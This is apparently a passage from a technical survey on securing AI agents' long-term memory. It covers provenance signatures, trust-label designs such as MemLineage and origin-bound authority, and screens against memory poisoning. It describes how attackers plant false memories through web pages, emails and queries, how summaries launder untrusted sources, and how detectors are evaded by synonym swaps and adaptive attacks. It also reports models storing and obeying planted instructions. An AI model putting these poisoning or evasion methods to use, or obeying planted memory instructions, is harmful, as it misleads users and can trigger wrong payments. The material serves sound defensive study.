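If 1% of messages are erased, a fact based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 has a 37% chance. In the test, erasing 1% of messages made 73.0% of derived memories unreadable when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it read four messages at a time. Writing new summaries from the remaining messages restored answer quality after the 1% erasure, but required more model calls. Consolidating from small groups of events therefore reduces the work needed after a later erasure.

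Erasure can also fail when copies remain outside the encrypted store. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into its history table. Linera itself leaves the links between memories, their sizes and their creation times readable. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, on whether the remaining metadata can identify a person, and on how long the operator keeps them.

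## Recording who wrote each fact and what it came from

Hashes can reveal tampering with an event record because events should never change. A stored fact may need updating, though, and after a correct update it no longer matches its old hash, just as it wouldn't after an intruder's edit. To tell the two apart, an auditor must know who made each change and which event justified it.

### Comparing snapshots of the fact store

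A fact store that supports this check needs a procedure with four parts:

1. Versions: each update adds a new version of the fact and leaves the old one alone.
2. Signatures: the program that writes a version signs its text, its version number and the number of its source event.
3. Snapshots: a separate program regularly copies the whole fact store and lodges the copy's hash with an outside party, as with the roots of the event log.
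4. Matching: for every difference between two snapshots, the auditor looks for a signed write by an authorised writer and a source event that supports the new value.

The Claude platform already creates a version that cannot be altered each time a memory changes, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. It also records who performed an operation when it happens, according to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*. The same interface has a call for redacting a version, so an auditor should ask who may use it.

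AWS's memory service for agents keeps a history of changes by marking outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them. In *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, AWS warns that this history won't show whether someone altered a record outside the normal process. It recommends storing an HMAC, a code computed from the record and a secret key, with each sensitive record and recomputing it on every read. Anyone with the key to check an HMAC can also create one, so signatures are better for an outside auditor, who needs only the public key to check them.

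Signatures on individual versions do not reveal a missing version. If an intruder deletes "45 days" and marks the signed "30 days" version as current again, every remaining signature is still valid. An auditor can catch this by rebuilding the fact store from its logged writes and comparing the result with the live store. Any difference must come from a change that bypassed the log. *ChronoMem* (2026), a system for undoing memory changes, uses the same rebuilding method. It stores each write as an unchangeable event and builds every snapshot from the log up to that point.

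Suppose an auditor compares the snapshots of 1 June and 1 July and finds three differences:

| Fact about the supplier | 1 June | 1 July | Signed write | Source event | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact person | Anna | Ben | Yes | Email of 9 June introducing Ben | Explained |
| Delivery day | Monday | Thursday | Yes | Email about the new logo | Source does not support the change |
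| Payment terms | 45 days | 60 days | None | None | Unexplained |

The change to 60 days moves the due date of the 1 June invoice from 16 July to 31 July, so the company would pay late. The auditor should first search the mail server's own log for a message about new terms, because the event store may have missed one. If there is no such message, the cause may be tampering, but a clerk may also have agreed to 60 days by phone and typed the figure into the database. That would be a silent modification of a true fact, which the clerk could correct by recording the call as an event and adding a signed version that cites it. Until this is settled, the assistant should keep to 45 days, the last value with an explanation.

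An intruder who can use the consolidation step's signing key could give "60 days" a valid signature. The auditor could then detect the forgery only by finding that the source event is missing, so the auditor has to check both the signature and the source.

Snapshots also miss a change that someone reverses before the next snapshot. If the terms went to 60 days on 5 June and back to 45 on 20 June, the two monthly snapshots would match, although the assistant might have scheduled payments in between. Daily snapshots shorten this gap, and a signature check on every read would have stopped the assistant from using an unsigned value. In AWS's *Secure agent memory and state*, checks on every read appear only at the fourth of five maturity levels, so an auditor shouldn't assume a system has them.

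### Which sources may change a fact?

A matching event is not enough if its source had no right to change the fact. Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a fact store in which a model proposes facts but fixed rules decide what happens to them. User messages, tool results and code changes have trust level 3, documents have level 2, and the agent's own statements have level 1. The program applies one of five rules to each proposed value:

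- Introduce: if the store has no current value and the source has level 2 or 3, add the value.
- Hold: if the store has no current value and the source has level 1, keep the value out of use until a more trusted source states it.
- Restate: if the value is the same, add the event to the fact's list of sources.
- Supersede: if the value is different and the source is at least as trusted, close the old value and open the new one.
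- Dispute: if the value is different and the source is less trusted, keep it for audit but never show it to the agent.

The program also checks that the proposed value appears in the text of the event it cites. This removes invented values, but a value would pass even if the text denied it.

In a simulated coding project, Islam and colleagues asked 67 questions where an outdated document or the agent's own guess had contradicted the user. LEDGER answered 62 correctly, compared with 31 for a model that read the full history. It also correctly answered 69 of 93 questions about past values, compared with 27 for a version of Mem0 that overwrites facts. Islam and colleagues wrote the test around the same trust ranking that LEDGER uses, so these results show how well the rules work when the ranking is right. LEDGER failed 47 of 512 questions, mostly because a model missed a statement or did not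 link a question to the right fact. None of the failures came from applying a rule wrongly.

The ranking itself can be wrong. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a newer, correct document cannot override an older statement by the user, and that a mistaken tool result can. If the finance manager had told the assistant "30 days" in March and the program treated the supplier's email of 12 May as a document, the correct new terms would remain in dispute. If the program treated the email as a tool result because a mail tool had fetched it, any sender could override the finance manager. A builder should therefore set authority by sender and by type of fact, so that a supplier writing from a verified address may propose new terms but only the finance manager may approve them.

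### When the agent acts on an old version

If a store keeps old versions, the retrieval step may return one as if it were current. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this with five memory systems and nine models. They loaded each store with a policy that the organisation had withdrawn and the policy that replaced it. For example, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new one forbade this. They then asked an ordinary question and recorded what the store returned and what the agent did.

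No system enforced the withdrawal in every case. Some never recorded it, some recorded it but did not show it to the application, and some showed it but still returned the old policy. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the withdrawn one above its replacement in every scenario. The agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. In the usual setup, the agent sees only the text of each fact, so it cannot tell which of two conflicting policies is out of date.

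Some of these faults depend on the configuration. By default, Mem0 withheld an old policy that had an explicit expiry date, but when it had to detect the change from ordinary text, it added the new policy without retiring the old one. The self-hosted edition of Zep returned withdrawn facts without their status, but Zep's hosted service now lets callers filter facts by their dates.

Signatures do not show whether a policy is still in force, because the organisation really did write the old one. The program has to check that a fact is still in force each time it reads one. Shen and colleagues built a guard between the agent and the store that removes withdrawn or conflicting facts. The guard works only if the store shows a fact's status or the two texts state incompatible values. For the purchasing assistant, a simpler protection is to make the database query return only current versions by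 default, and to give auditors a separate query for old versions.

### Signing a summary of an untrusted page

The checks so far rely on the writer of a fact to vouch for its content. A language model can undermine them by summarising something it should not have trusted. Suppose the assistant reads a web page that falsely claims the supplier now gives all customers 60 days. It writes "supplier gives 60 days" in its notes and signs the note with its own key. A week later, the consolidation step turns the note into a fact and signs that too. Both signatures are valid, both writers had permission, and the fact cites a real event, the writing of the note, but the web page appears nowhere in the fact's record.

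Xu, Xiao and colleagues call this laundering in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026). In their example, a web page tells the agent to resume a workflow, and the summary describes the instruction as the user's own way of working. They tested summaries by six small open-weight models, using tasks based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. Between 95.8% and 100% of the summaries presented outside content as the user's history or as an established procedure. With one model, only 8.3% of the attacks led to the harmful action, but 99.0% of the summaries had lost the true source. An audit that counts only harmful actions would therefore miss most of the memories with lost sources.

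Zhan and colleagues reduced a similar fault by instructing the model to preserve who said what. Xu and colleagues show that wording alone is not enough for payments. When they added readable source notes to the summaries but no check before the action, most attacks in their synthetic cases still succeeded. Filtering the summaries afterwards did not help either, because the source information was already gone.

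Their remedy keeps the source labels in fields that the model cannot write, and gives each claim no more authority than its least trusted source:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it

An event recorded by the platform, such as a user confirming a particular purchase, can raise the authority only for that purchase. Before a payment, the program looks up the stored facts behind the recipient, amount and other details, and requires user confirmation for each. Zep's *Memory security best practices* makes the same principle its central rule, that memory is evidence for a decision and never permission to act.

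### How MemLineage follows a fact back to its sources

A source label must survive several rounds of summarising, often in different sessions. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, published a design for this in May 2026. Every entry carries its own provenance and a list of the entries that influenced it. If the assistant's note about 60 days became a fact, the entry would look like this:

| Field | Value for the "60 days" fact |
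| --- | --- |
| Identifier | A unique number |
| Content | "Supplier gives 60 days" |
| Writer | The assistant |
| Hash of the source data | Hash of the original web page |
| Hash of the context | Hash of the text the model was reading when it wrote |
| Trust level | 3, external |
| Parents | The assistant's note |
| Weights | 0.9, the note's estimated influence |
| Time and random value | When the program wrote it, and a value that makes the entry unique |
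| Signature | Made with the assistant's key, over all other fields |

The trust levels are 0 (trusted), 1 (derived from trusted entries), 2 (derived from untrusted entries) and 3 (external), with higher numbers being less safe. The signature covers the trust level, so changing an entry's level invalidates its signature. The program also adds each entry to a Merkle log and records deletions as new log entries. When the agent retrieves an entry, the program checks the signature and the log, and drops the entry if either check fails.

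The parents and weights form a graph of derivations. An entry's parents are the entries that were in the context window when the agent wrote it. Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set each parent's weight. The program can give every parent a weight of 1, use a second model to score each parent's influence from 0 to 1, or measure the writing model's attention to each parent. Measuring attention requires access to the model's internals, and they did not report results for it.

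These weights measure influence, not support. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. The fact store therefore needs to record both the event each fact cites as evidence and the full list of what the model read. If it recorded only cited evidence, a page could influence a summary without being recorded.

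MemLineage sets the label of a new entry with one rule, in which τ is a threshold chosen by the builder:

trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents p with weight w(p, c) > τ

So an entry is only as trusted as the least trusted parent that strongly influenced it. The web page's label passes to the note and then to the fact.

Ouyang and Hou prove that if a chain of entries starts at level 2 or 3, and every weight along it is above τ, then the last entry is also at level 2 or 3. If a parent is at level 2 or higher and its weight is above τ, the rule takes the maximum over a set that includes this parent, so the child must be at level 2 or higher too. The same argument applies to each later link. The theorem follows almost directly from the rule, and in practice it depends on the program recording every parent and on the weights staying above τ.

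The last part of MemLineage checks sensitive actions, such as payments, file changes and messages to outside addresses, before they run. The program finds the stored entries that the action's details rely on and reads their trust labels. Separate rules define which sources may supply each detail. For example, a web page may never supply the recipient of a transfer. If an untrusted entry supplied a detail, the program can refuse the action, ask the user, remove the entry and let the agent try again, or replace the detail with one from a trusted source. For an invoice of 1 June, it could refuse a due date based on "60 days" and calculate 16 July from the confirmed terms.

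### Losing the trail at the fifth summary

A second model might give lower weights as a text moves further from its source. Ouyang and Hou model this with a starting weight of 0.9 that falls by 30% at each step:

weight at step k = 0.9 × 0.7^(k − 1)

With a threshold of 0.30, a chain of five summaries that begins with the web page gets these labels:

| Summary | Weight of its parent | Above 0.30? | Label |
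| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | External |
| 2 | 0.63 | Yes | External |
| 3 | 0.44 | Yes | External |
| 4 | 0.31 | Yes | External |
| 5 | 0.22 | No | Trusted |

The fifth summary becomes fully trusted because MemLineage treats an entry as trusted when it finds no parent above the threshold. A higher threshold makes this happen sooner. At 0.50, the third summary already has no parent above the threshold. A builder who tested only one round of summarising would conclude that 0.30 was safe. Ouyang and Hou recommend 0.10 for chains of five summaries, but on the same schedule a chain of eight would fall below that threshold too, since the eighth weight is about 0.07.

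The falling weights come from a script, not from measurements on a real model. A real judge compares each summary with its immediate parent, and the fifth paraphrase may be as close to the fourth as the first was to the original, so the actual weights could stay high. They could also drop suddenly when a summary mixes in many other entries. A builder should measure them on chains of the agent's own summaries before relying on any threshold above zero.

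### How strong is the evidence for MemLineage?

Ouyang and Hou's main test used fixed attack messages and a scripted agent, so the same inputs always gave the same result. They also tested six banking cases from AgentDojo with a live model, GPT-5.3 Codex.

| Test | No defence | Signatures and log only | MemLineage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted: false entry from an unregistered writer | Attack succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
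| Scripted: false entry signed by the agent | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded | Blocked |
| Scripted: agent's summary of an untrusted source | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded | Blocked |
| Live model, ordinary settings | 1 of 6 succeeded | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Live model, told to trust records in tool results | 6 of 6 succeeded | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The scripted results confirm that the program does what its rules require and show what signatures do not protect against. They do not measure how often the defence would work against an attacker who adapts to it. With ordinary settings, the live model resisted most attacks without any defence, so a difference of one case in six is weak evidence. The other live test shows that the final check can stop an agent that follows every instruction it finds, but Ouyang and Hou deliberately made that agent vulnerable.

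AgentDojo also has no memory that lasts between sessions, so the banking cases test the check before a payment, not the tracking of sources across summaries. In a smaller test, a live model summarised an untrusted document in one session and read only the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3 Codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never did, although the 95% interval for the attack's success rate extends to 16%.

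Under ordinary settings, the program completed five of the six banking tasks when it replaced a bad detail with a good one, and four when it refused instead. The results for replacement are probably too favourable because the trusted values came from the benchmark's own answers. A real assistant would need an authenticated source, such as the bank's invoice records.

Ouyang and Hou test the default of treating an entry as trusted if it has no strong parent. One attack succeeded when the agent wrote an entry without naming its untrusted parent, and another when the untrusted page had a weight of 0.20, below the threshold of 0.30. By default, the program fills in missing parents from the most recent retrieval only. From their description, it would omit a page that the agent read before another search, even if the page was still in the context window. A builder should instead take the parents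 from everything in the window.

Writing and signing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7 milliseconds. These times exclude scoring influence with a second model.

### Binding authority to the original source

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026), published in June 2026, proposes a design in which a fact's original source determines whether it is trusted. The paper identifies three ways in which false content can come to look trustworthy: the agent can summarise it, a trusted tool can repeat it, or an attacker can plant several copies that seem to confirm one another.

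The program labels each entry by the channel through which it arrived, never by what it contains. Content from outside cannot justify an action, and anything derived from that content inherits the restriction. A trusted tool's result inherits it as well if the tool received untrusted input. Before a payment, the program goes through these steps:

1. Identify the values that matter, such as the recipient.
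2. Check whether any untrusted entry pushed the agent towards those values. If not, allow the payment.
3. If at least two independent trusted sources give the same values, allow it.
4. If the user has authorised this exact payment, allow it once.
5. Otherwise, refuse and ask the user to confirm.

Two sources count as independent only if different organisations or administrators run them and they rely on separate data. An internal contract register and a bank's confirmation service would qualify, but two services from the same vendor would not.

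Louck supports the design with three results about a small formal model with three memory entries, at most two sessions and a requirement of two independent sources. First, checks that rely on content or on alterable derivation links can fail. Second, an attack can succeed if entries aren't labeled when they are written. Third, no attack succeeds against the full design. A program confirmed the third result by examining all 3,270 states the model can reach, and also checked that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. The argument that this holds for any number of entries and sessions is still partly done by hand.

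The proof does not cover wrong labels. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the program will still label the tool's results as trusted. Louck requires two sources partly to limit this damage, but the requirement applies only when an untrusted entry has pushed the value. A false value that came only from the compromised tool would pass at step 2. The design also doesn't protect the assistant's answers, so the assistant could still tell a colleague that the supplier gives 60 days.

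The formal result that lineage fails depends on the assumption that a paraphrase can change an entry's content and derivation link but not its origin label. MemLineage with a weight of 1 for every parent would keep the link, provided that the program recorded the page as a parent. Origin-bound authority needs the same information, because a program can't pass a page's label to a summary without knowing that the language model had read the page. Louck accepts that a lineage system with reliable origin labels would be an instance of origin-bound authority. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in how they handle incomplete records and whether they require independent confirmation, rather than in what they record.

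### Blocking useful facts or missing a bad source

Every design has to choose what to do with an entry whose ancestry is unclear. Louck compared the options on three models, with a simplified lineage check in place of MemLineage itself:

| Policy | Attacks through summaries that succeeded | Attacks through trusted tools that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed when ancestry was unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
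| Lineage, trusted by default | 78% | 74% | 100% |
| Lineage, untrusted by default | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last row appears to show no drawbacks because Louck counts some of them elsewhere. In a larger comparison, the design made the user confirm every legitimate action that was based only on an outside source. Removing the route through two independent sources cut the share of tasks completed from 96% to 77%, so the design's usefulness depends heavily on having such sources.

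This problem affects the purchasing assistant's most important fact. The supplier's genuine email of 12 May comes from outside, just as a forged one would, so under Louck's rules the assistant could not use "45 days" for a payment until two trusted sources confirmed it or the user approved that payment. If the user had to approve every invoice, they would soon do it without checking carefully. It is better for the finance manager to check the change once and tell the assistant the new terms. The manager's message then becomes an event with its own authority, which the next version of the fact can cite.

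When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the source labels, their strict check still stopped every attack, but the share of legitimate actions it allowed fell to 81.4%. When they forged 10% of the user confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. These results are a reason to protect the labels at least as well as the facts.

The check can also block legitimate actions if it judges the whole context window at once. Ouyang and Hou tested 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted material appeared together. A rule that refused any action with untrusted text in the context window blocked all 13. Checking the source of each detail separately allowed nine, some after the program had replaced an attacker's value.

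Missed ancestry is the worse mistake for a payment, because an unnecessary question takes a minute but a wrong transfer may be irreversible. An assistant that pays suppliers should therefore count everything in the context window as a parent, use a threshold of zero and treat an entry without parents as untrusted unless it came directly from an authorised person or system. When answering questions, the assistant can use untrusted facts if it names their source. Consolidating one supplier at a time also helps, because a doubtful web page then affects only the facts about that supplier.

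## Screening for false entries planted through normal use

Source labels limit the effects of a doubtful page, but an auditor cannot use them to identify which stored entries are false. To find those entries, a builder can add screens against memory poisoning, which examine the entries or monitor how the agent uses them. A screen's usefulness depends on both how many attacks it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

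### How false entries get in

Three attacks established the subject. AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) assumes an attacker who can write to the store directly. Its false entries match a chosen phrase, so the retrieval step selects them whenever a query contains that phrase. In MINJA (Dong et al., 2025), an attacker with only ordinary user access sends queries that lead the agent to save false reasoning among its past answers, and the agent later reuses it for other people. MemoryGraft (Srivastava and He, 2025) plants false records of past successes for the agent to imitate. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) reports that ten such records in a store of 110 made up 48% of what the agent retrieved.

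| Route | Example for the purchasing assistant | Where the false content ends up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emails, documents and web pages | A page states false payment terms for the supplier | The event store, as a correct record of what the agent read, then the fact store if a model saves the claim |
| Ordinary user queries | A user's questions treat two suppliers as the same company | Saved questions and answers that the agent reuses as examples |
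| Shared experience records | An imported record describes a payment that went well without a bank-details check | The event store, or a stored procedure based on it |

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways an agent comes to save such content. The agent may obey an instruction in the text to remember something, or decide that the text fits a general rule to save useful information. It may carry the text over when it summarises a long session, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, along with any false steps in it. A false procedure does more harm than a false fact because the agent follows it directly. An agent that refines its own procedures may also treat every run without an error as confirmation that the procedure is correct.

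### How often the attacks work

In their June 2026 study, Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. On average, 50.46% of the attacks got a false entry into memory, and 41.05% of those entries changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. Combining the two rates for each class of attack gives a success rate across both stages of about 43% on HERMES and about 5% on OpenClaw. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a memory search.

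Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues used stronger models and attacks in *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026). They used an automated search to refine text that, when placed in documents, led an assistant to store a false memory about its user. The table gives results for models that manage their own memory. The last column covers later tasks on a related topic, and counts only cases where the false memory was in the context window.

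| Model | Stored a false preference or belief | Stored a false instruction about actions | Acted on the instruction later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

The retrieval step selected the false memory in 90% to 98% of later sessions on a related topic, and in 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Over all three stages, 41.0% to 73.9% of attacks on preferences succeeded on related topics, and 3.0% to 66.0% of attacks on actions. (The paper's introduction gives 60–89% as the retrieval rate, but in its results this is how often agents acted on a memory they had already retrieved.)

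A less skilled attacker would succeed much less often against some models. When Pulipaka and colleagues put the false claim in a made-up user review, GPT-5.5 stored 4.2% of the false preferences and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored none, but DeepSeek V4-Pro stored 79.0%. They also tried 25 attacks on each of the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. They had chosen attacks that already worked in the main test, so this confirms that the products are vulnerable but does not measure how often attacks would succeed.

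The *MemPoison* benchmark (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) covers more kinds of store. In 1,227 cases run on ten models, false memories produced the attacker's intended answer 62.55% of the time when the agent had no defence. Stores that kept messages whole were the most vulnerable and fact stores the least, which Gao and colleagues attribute to extraction breaking up and diluting the false message. False content did more damage when it came from tool results or other agents than when it came from the user.

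### Genuine memories crowd out false ones

The original MINJA paper reported that over 95% of attacks got a false record into the agent's memory and that, on most datasets, over 70% changed a later answer. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) found that these rates depend heavily on what else is in memory. The attack tried to make a hospital-records agent answer a question about one patient with another patient's data. With an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with Llama-3.1-8B. With six genuine records already present, two of them about the same patient, those rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. The genuine records resembled the question more closely, so they made up most of the three records retrieved.

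The rates rose to 38% and 27.27% when the agent retrieved ten records. By then the store probably held only ten, six genuine and four planted, so the agent would have read all of them. Sunil and colleagues tested one pair of patients with 50 wordings of the attack, and their agent compared records letter by letter instead of by meaning. The direction of the effect is credible, but the exact rates may not apply to other agents.

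A larger store does not help against every attack. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) planted false entries in a store of 1,000. MINJA's entries appeared in the results for 14% of the targeted queries, and AgentPoison's appeared for all queries that contained its trigger phrase. Even at 14%, an agent that answered 16 targeted queries would have a 91% chance of retrieving a false entry at least once, if each query were an independent chance.

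### Known incidents

Cisco researchers found a method, which they named MemoryTrap, for compromising the memory of the coding agent Claude Code. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco's Idan Habler explains that the attacker's content reached the stored memory and other instructions that the agent trusted, so it could influence later sessions. One poisoned entry could also spread to other users and to subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. Cisco disclosed the method, and the vulnerability has since been fixed. Habler does not mention any victims.

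Dash and colleagues also cite incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Pulipaka and colleagues cite the Microsoft and Amazon work as evidence that malicious web pages and planted recommendations can corrupt memory in realistic settings. Neither study estimates how often agents in ordinary use encounter such attacks, so anyone planning a screen has to assume a rate.

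### Scanning before an entry is written

The simplest screen reads incoming text, or the entry a model proposes to save, and rejects anything suspicious. Dash and colleagues tried four detectors designed for prompt injection, which is text written to take control of an agent. The best, PromptArmor, flagged 67.67% of attacks and 1.00% of harmless texts. It caught 84.44% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary content. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 61.60%.

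A builder can also instruct the model not to save anything that a document tells it to save. One set of optimised instructions cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false preferences to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when Pulipaka and colleagues let the attack adapt to those instructions. Scanning documents with a separate model looked more promising. The best scanner scored above 0.96 for locating the hostile passage for removal, but Pulipaka and colleagues' main results do not show how it would perform against an attacker who adapted to it.

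Checking entries one at a time can also miss a falsehood spread over several entries that each look harmless, a weakness MemPoison was designed to expose. Some of its cases spread a falsehood this way. Others plant a single false entry, or an instruction that takes effect only in a particular situation, such as preparing a month-end report. The figures measure how often the agent gave the attacker's answer.

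| Defence | One false entry | Spread over several | Dormant until triggered | All cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% |
| Model judges each entry before writing | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% |
| Reliable sources favoured at retrieval | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 52.42% |
| Combined defences | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 10.7% |

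For example, one email might tell the purchasing assistant that the supplier has two payment schedules, a second that the shorter one is now standard, and a third that it allows 10 days. A screen is unlikely to reject any of them. Favouring reliable sources at retrieval helps here because the assistant needs all three parts to reach the false conclusion, but it does little against a single dormant entry.

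The combined defences lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks only from 94.40% to 93.77%, but this does not show how they would treat genuine changes. For example, a consistency check could flag the supplier's real email of 12 May because it contradicted the stored figure of 30 days.

A model's own trust scores can be too strict or too lenient. Sunil and colleagues had a model rate each candidate memory from 0 to 1 and stored only those with high scores. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, so the memory stayed empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 and gave each a perfect score, although 54 of them were poisoned. A second trust check at retrieval would have let all 54 through.

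Sharma argues that no fixed filter that looks only at an entry's content can guarantee protection, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant falsehood that passes. The proof is loose, since a filter that rejected everything would be an exception, but the argument holds for a useful filter. For example, "supplier gives 45 days" and "supplier gives 10 days" differ by one number, and a filter can't tell from the wording which is true.

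### Scoring how closely an entry matches recent queries

Gowda's detector, MEMSAD, relies on the fact that a false entry does nothing unless the agent retrieves it. An attacker therefore has to make the entry resemble the queries it is meant to affect, and that resemblance can give it away. For each new entry c, the program calculates:

score(c) = ½ × highest similarity to a recent query + ½ × average similarity to recent queries

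It compares the score with those of known harmless entries, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and flags the entry if:

score(c) > μ + 2σ

Suppose harmless entries have an average score of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.06, so the threshold is 0.42. A new entry with a highest similarity of 0.75 and an average similarity of 0.25 scores 0.50, so the program flags it.

Gowda proves that, if the detector uses only the highest similarity, any small continuous change to an entry's embedding that lowers its score also makes the entry harder to retrieve. The guarantee for the combined score is weaker and needs an extra assumption. But attackers change words, so they cannot move an embedding smoothly. Replacing four or five words per entry with synonyms evaded detection in 80% to 100% of cases and did not affect retrieval.

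Even without synonyms, the detector missed most attacks at its ordinary settings. It caught none of AgentPoison's entries, 40% of MINJA's and 20% of those from InjecMEM, an attack that needs one interaction. It flagged no harmless entries, and the 95% interval for its false positive rate extends to 0.4%. When Gowda calibrated it on queries containing AgentPoison's phrase, it caught all of that attack's entries, but a defender would first have to see such queries.

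The false positive rate may also be higher in real use, because the 1,000 harmless entries were synthetic and covered a wide mix of topics. In a purchasing assistant, users ask about payment terms constantly, so a genuine email about new terms would match their queries as closely as a forged one.

A weighted combination of several defences caught every attack in Gowda's main test without false alarms. Half of the weight went to a watermark that the program adds to legitimate entries, which also caught every attack on its own. Gowda warns that the watermark fails when the agent saves entries automatically through a route the defender does not control.

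### Agreement among memories

A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares several lines of reasoning and looks for memories that lead to a different conclusion from the rest. Sharma tested a simplified imitation in which the model answers once with its retrieved memories and once from its own knowledge. If the answers differ, the program uses the one from the model's own knowledge. With one planted entry, the attack succeeded in 3.8% of 450 trials.

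That result probably overstates how useful the imitation would be. Sharma's questions were about the policies of an invented company, which no model could know from training, so the two answers differed whenever a planted entry had an effect. A correct memory about such a policy would also make the answers differ, and the program would discard it too.

Sharma's own design, SMSR, limits how much a few entries can influence an answer. It first ignores any entry without a valid HMAC, which stopped every attack that wrote to the store without the key. It then deals with false entries that the agent itself has signed. The program retrieves the 20 most relevant entries, picks five at random and has the model answer from those. It does this five times and takes the majority answer. If m is the number of retrieved entries, t the number of planted ones among them and k the size of each sample, the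 chance that a sample is clean is:

P(clean) = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one planted entry among 20, the chance is 15/20, or 75%, so each sample has a 25% chance of including the false entry. The attack can win only if at least three of the five samples include it:

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.104

The attack's success rate therefore cannot exceed 10.4%, even if the model acts on the false entry every time it receives it. In 450 trials the rate was 8.0%, compared with 93% to 100% without the defence. Sharma also ran a more realistic test in which an attacker used the agent normally and the agent wrote the false entry itself. In that test, SMSR reduced the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

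The limit rises with the number of false entries retrieved, to 40.2% for two and 68.4% for three, so the operator has to remove near-duplicates and cap how much one user can write. The limit is also high when the store is small. With ten genuine entries and one false one, it was 41.5%, and the measured rate was 37.8%.

Counting votes by identical text can favour the attacker, because false answers tend to repeat the same claim in the same words while genuine ones vary. On one set of 15 questions, 93.3% of attacks succeeded with this method, compared with 13.3% when a second model labelled the answers by meaning. With the second model, each question takes ten model calls instead of one, and the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%.

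Both designs can also filter out true updates. If only one of 20 retrieved entries contains the change to 45 days, then by the same arithmetic it has at most a 10.4% chance of appearing in three of the five samples. Sharma's small loss of accuracy suggests that most of the test questions did not depend on a single entry, but questions about payment terms often do. The assistant should therefore look up the supplier's current, approved terms directly, and use voting only for questions that several independent records can answer.

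### Watching what the agent does

A monitor can look for suspicious sequences of actions and ignore the text of memories. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied agents that read a false instruction from memory and then sent information to an attacker. When the agent could obtain the instruction only through a logged memory tool, it read from memory before the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks.

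Leong earlier recommended this sequence as a first filter for attacks, but has withdrawn the claim that it makes a deployable detector. An agent that looks up a colleague's preferences before emailing her produces the same sequence. Across 13 models and 4,160 runs, the false positive rate ranged from 24.7% to 57.6%. In one test, a rule against unfamiliar recipients flagged all 129 legitimate external business emails, and the rule combined with the memory sequence still flagged 45%.

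A false positive rate of 24.7% may sound tolerable, but attacks are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 100 of them are attacks. The other 9,900 are harmless:

false alarms = 9,900 × 0.247 ≈ 2,445

Even if the detector catches all 100 attacks, only 3.9% of its 2,545 alarms are real. Leong's own upper limit for this attack rate is 3.85%. The same calculation for other screens gives very different workloads. Dash and colleagues tested their screen on incoming texts instead of actions, so the 10,000 items in those rows are texts.

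| Screen | Attacks caught out of 100 | False alarms out of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory sequence, lowest false positive rate | 100 (assumed) | 2,445 | 3.9% |
| Memory sequence, highest false positive rate | 100 (assumed) | 5,702 | 1.7% |
| CommandSans | 52 | 4,455 | 1.2% |
| PromptArmor | 68 | 99 | 41% |
| PIGuard | 38 | 33 | 54% |

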